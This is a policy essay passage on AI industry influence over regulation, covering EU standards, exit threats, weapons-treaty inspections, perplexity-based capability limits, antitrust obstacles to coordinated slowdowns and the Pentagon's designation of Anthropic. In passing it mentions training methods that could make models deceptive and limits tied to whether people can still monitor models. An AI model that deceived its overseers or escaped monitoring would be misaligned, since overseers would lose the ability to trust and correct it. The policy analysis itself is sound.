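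Companies dominate partly because writing standards takes years and they pay their employees for the time. They can also gain from slow progress. The committee missed its 2025 deadline, and the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed to postpone the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

The EU pays for some consumer and trade union representatives to attend standards meetings, and could pay for more. The Commission can also write its own specifications if the standards bodies are late or produce something inadequate. Even if the Commission seldom uses this power, it gives companies a reason not to stall, since they may have less say in the Commission's rules.

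### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, a fifth of it from the EU, would lose about $10 billion a year by leaving, far more than most safety rules would cost it.

Some companies do carry out such threats. When Canada required large platforms to pay for news in 2023, Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there, while Google negotiated and agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year. Meta lost little by removing news because news brought it little revenue. Officials can judge an AI company's threat by asking what the company would lose by carrying it out. A small country can make leaving less attractive by copying the requirements of a larger market, so that a developer has almost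 no extra work to do. It should also avoid running its hospitals or tax office on a single developer's model, because the threat is strongest when the government is a customer.

### Two treaties and two industries

Companies' influence doesn't always weaken rules. In the 1980s, American chemical companies began working with negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention. They explained how plants kept records and which secrets an inspector might see, and in 1989 a chemical plant in West Virginia hosted a trial inspection. The industry's trade association later urged the Senate to approve the treaty, including inspections of the association's own members.

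The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections, and from 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. The American drug companies' association opposed routine visits and would accept inspections only where a government had solid grounds to suspect a violation. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the negotiations collapsed.

| | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
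|---|---|---|
| **What companies feared losing** | Details of their processes | Microbes used in production, which a thief could grow from a tiny sample |
| **Cost to American companies if the US stayed out** | About $600 million a year in exports, by the industry's estimate | No comparable trade penalty |
| **What inspectors could look for** | Banned chemicals and missing quantities | Equipment that can make vaccines or weapons, and that staff can clean quickly |
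| **American military interests** | The US was already destroying its stockpile | Defensive research that officials wanted to keep secret |

The drug companies had some reason for their fears. In 1994 Russian officials visited two Pfizer sites under a separate arrangement between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the company disliked the experience. The American delegation also cited the risk to confidential business information among its reasons for rejecting the protocol.

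Other evidence suggests that the industry's opposition was not decisive. Britain, Germany and other European countries supported the protocol even though their large drug companies had similar complaints. By 2001 the draft already gave companies much of what they wanted by letting the host government decide how much visitors saw during a routine visit. The American delegation also objected that the protocol would not catch cheats and could expose work on defences against biological weapons. Weeks after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that the US had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial equipment to see how easily others could do it. Officials would have had trouble explaining such a project to inspectors.

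The industry probably made the protocol easier to reject by depriving it of a powerful American supporter, but the security objections might well have been enough on their own. The chemical companies gave their support largely because they would have lost exports if the US had stayed out.

A thief can copy an AI developer's model as easily as the drug companies' microbes. Restricting chip sales to countries outside a treaty could win developers' support for inspections, much as the trade rules won chemical companies' support. Governments could also start with trial audits at a few data centres whose owners agree. Companies would then have to base their objections on what inspectors actually did, and could suggest fixes.

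### Developers propose their own limits

Developers are now proposing how governments should measure the limits on their work. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before it passed each limit.

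OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity comes from pretraining loss, the measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = −(average of the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct token a probability of one in four, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, which means it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely options. If the probability rises to one in three, the loss falls to about 1.10 and the perplexity to 3. A limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity of, say, 3, and no lab could train a model below it until the lab had shown that people could still monitor what such a model did.

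A perplexity limit would have the clear advantage over a compute threshold of reflecting better training methods, which lower perplexity even when compute stays the same. Epoch AI notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that newer techniques have since weakened the link between pretraining compute and capability. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's decision to publish its figures and considers it a real sacrifice, because competitors can now see the company's progress.

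Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that OpenAI's post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026) argues in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the post, that the proposal is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh on the measure, which could support a strict limit, but it is fair to the proposal as it stands, because a lab could endorse all of it without having to delay any of its models.

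Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but, on its own, a poor basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers could game it, and a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Lorica adds, from the same reply, that reinforcement learning has its own alignment problems and that labs could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

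Suppose the floor is a perplexity of 3. Northmere, which is good at pretraining, reaches 3 and has to stop. Calder stays at 3.2 but spends heavily on reinforcement learning and ends up with the more capable model. The limit has slowed Northmere without restricting the more dangerous model. Calder would prefer this limit to one based on tests of finished models, while Northmere would prefer the tests. A developer's advice about measurement can be sincere and technically sound and still favour its own strengths.

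Perplexity also depends on the text. A model that has trained on a document predicts it unusually well, and computer code is easier to predict than poetry. OpenAI measured its losses on its own code, which other labs don't have. A public body would need to choose new text, keep it secret and run the test itself on each developer's model before the model undergoes reinforcement learning. It would also need to test the finished models, because only that would catch Calder.

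Developers can reasonably propose measures, because few other people know how to make them. The government should choose among several proposals, publish its reasons and keep the power to change the measures without the developers' consent. OpenAI has asked governments to develop common ways to measure progress and to set safety standards for when development should slow or stop.

Anthropic has also proposed legislation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, recommends risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace for the whole frontier. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic.

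### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before a model crossed a capability threshold. Sofi recounts that it dropped that promise in February 2026. Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". An agreement among the leading labs would solve this problem but might be illegal.

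The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, but each lab may slow down on its own for any reason. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published his first essay on pacing the frontier, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with his proposals the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, argue that the companies agreed to slow their progress and that subscribers would get less for their money.

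The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement existed, and four executives praising the same idea in public may not amount to one. If one did exist, safety may be a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful.

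Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. The Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961. The four companies can therefore campaign together for a law that slows them all down, but they risk damages if they privately agree to the same slowdown. This may explain why Pachocki's plan, as Kaplan describes it, has labs "individually" adopt common limits. A court could still ask whether the labs had decided separately.

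Amodei's September essay asked the US government to mediate talks between the labs or at least enable them, and the Associated Press reported that he wanted a narrow antitrust waiver. Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). AI companies also asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, but the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", a way of keeping competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

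Critics of an antitrust exemption for AI labs have a good example in the European Commission's 2021 decision to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million. The two companies and Daimler had discussed how to clean diesel exhaust and agreed not to compete by cleaning it better than the law required. They could lawfully have cooperated on the technology, but they used the same meetings to hold it back. AI labs with an exemption could similarly agree on a weak safety standard and present it as progress. The leading company would have a further reason to favor a slowdown, since it could preserve its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all.

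Hanley and Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026) and propose rules for how the companies hold safety talks. Existing law may already allow most of what the companies need. The Justice Department can tell a company in advance whether it would challenge a plan, and companies that register a joint research project face lower damages if a court later finds it illegal. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an exemption suggests. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

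The case for a waiver is strongest for urgent exchanges of information, such as a warning that a certain training method makes models deceptive. It is much weaker for limits on how fast companies develop or release models. A private agreement on pace would bind only the companies that joined, and any of them could leave. A government could impose the same limit by law without any agreement among the companies.

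### When governments use oversight as pressure

Governments can also use their powers over AI companies for purposes unrelated to safety. In 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. When it refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave it until 27 February 2026 to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to compel the company under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, or to declare it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic still refused, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using Claude in their military work. The US had previously used this designation mainly against companies with ties to foreign adversaries.

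The Pentagon had a serious argument, because elected governments decide how their armed forces fight, and a supplier that can change or restrict its software might do so during a war. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that by ending the contract and buying from someone else. The declaration also put Anthropic's business with other defence contractors at risk, so it looked to many people like a punishment.

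Courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's declaration that Anthropic is a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that the declaration under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the declaration under the other law by two votes to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

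The majority's reasoning could apply to almost any developer, because all of them can influence their models. A government that also ran a register and a testing programme would have more ways to apply pressure. If Northmere refused to sell a surveillance tool to the police, an official could threaten to suspend the registration of its main model, delay a safety test, or leak an auditor's list of its security weaknesses. Northmere might give in before any judge heard the case, since even Anthropic, with its large legal budget, waited almost seven months for the ruling in Washington.

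Legislators can make such threats less credible by keeping the agency that tests models separate from the departments that buy them. The law should allow the agency to act only on listed safety grounds and forbid officials to use registry or audit information for any other purpose. A court should also be able to suspend an order within days if the company shows that the government probably acted in retaliation. Under these limits, the agency could still stop a dangerous model, and the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.
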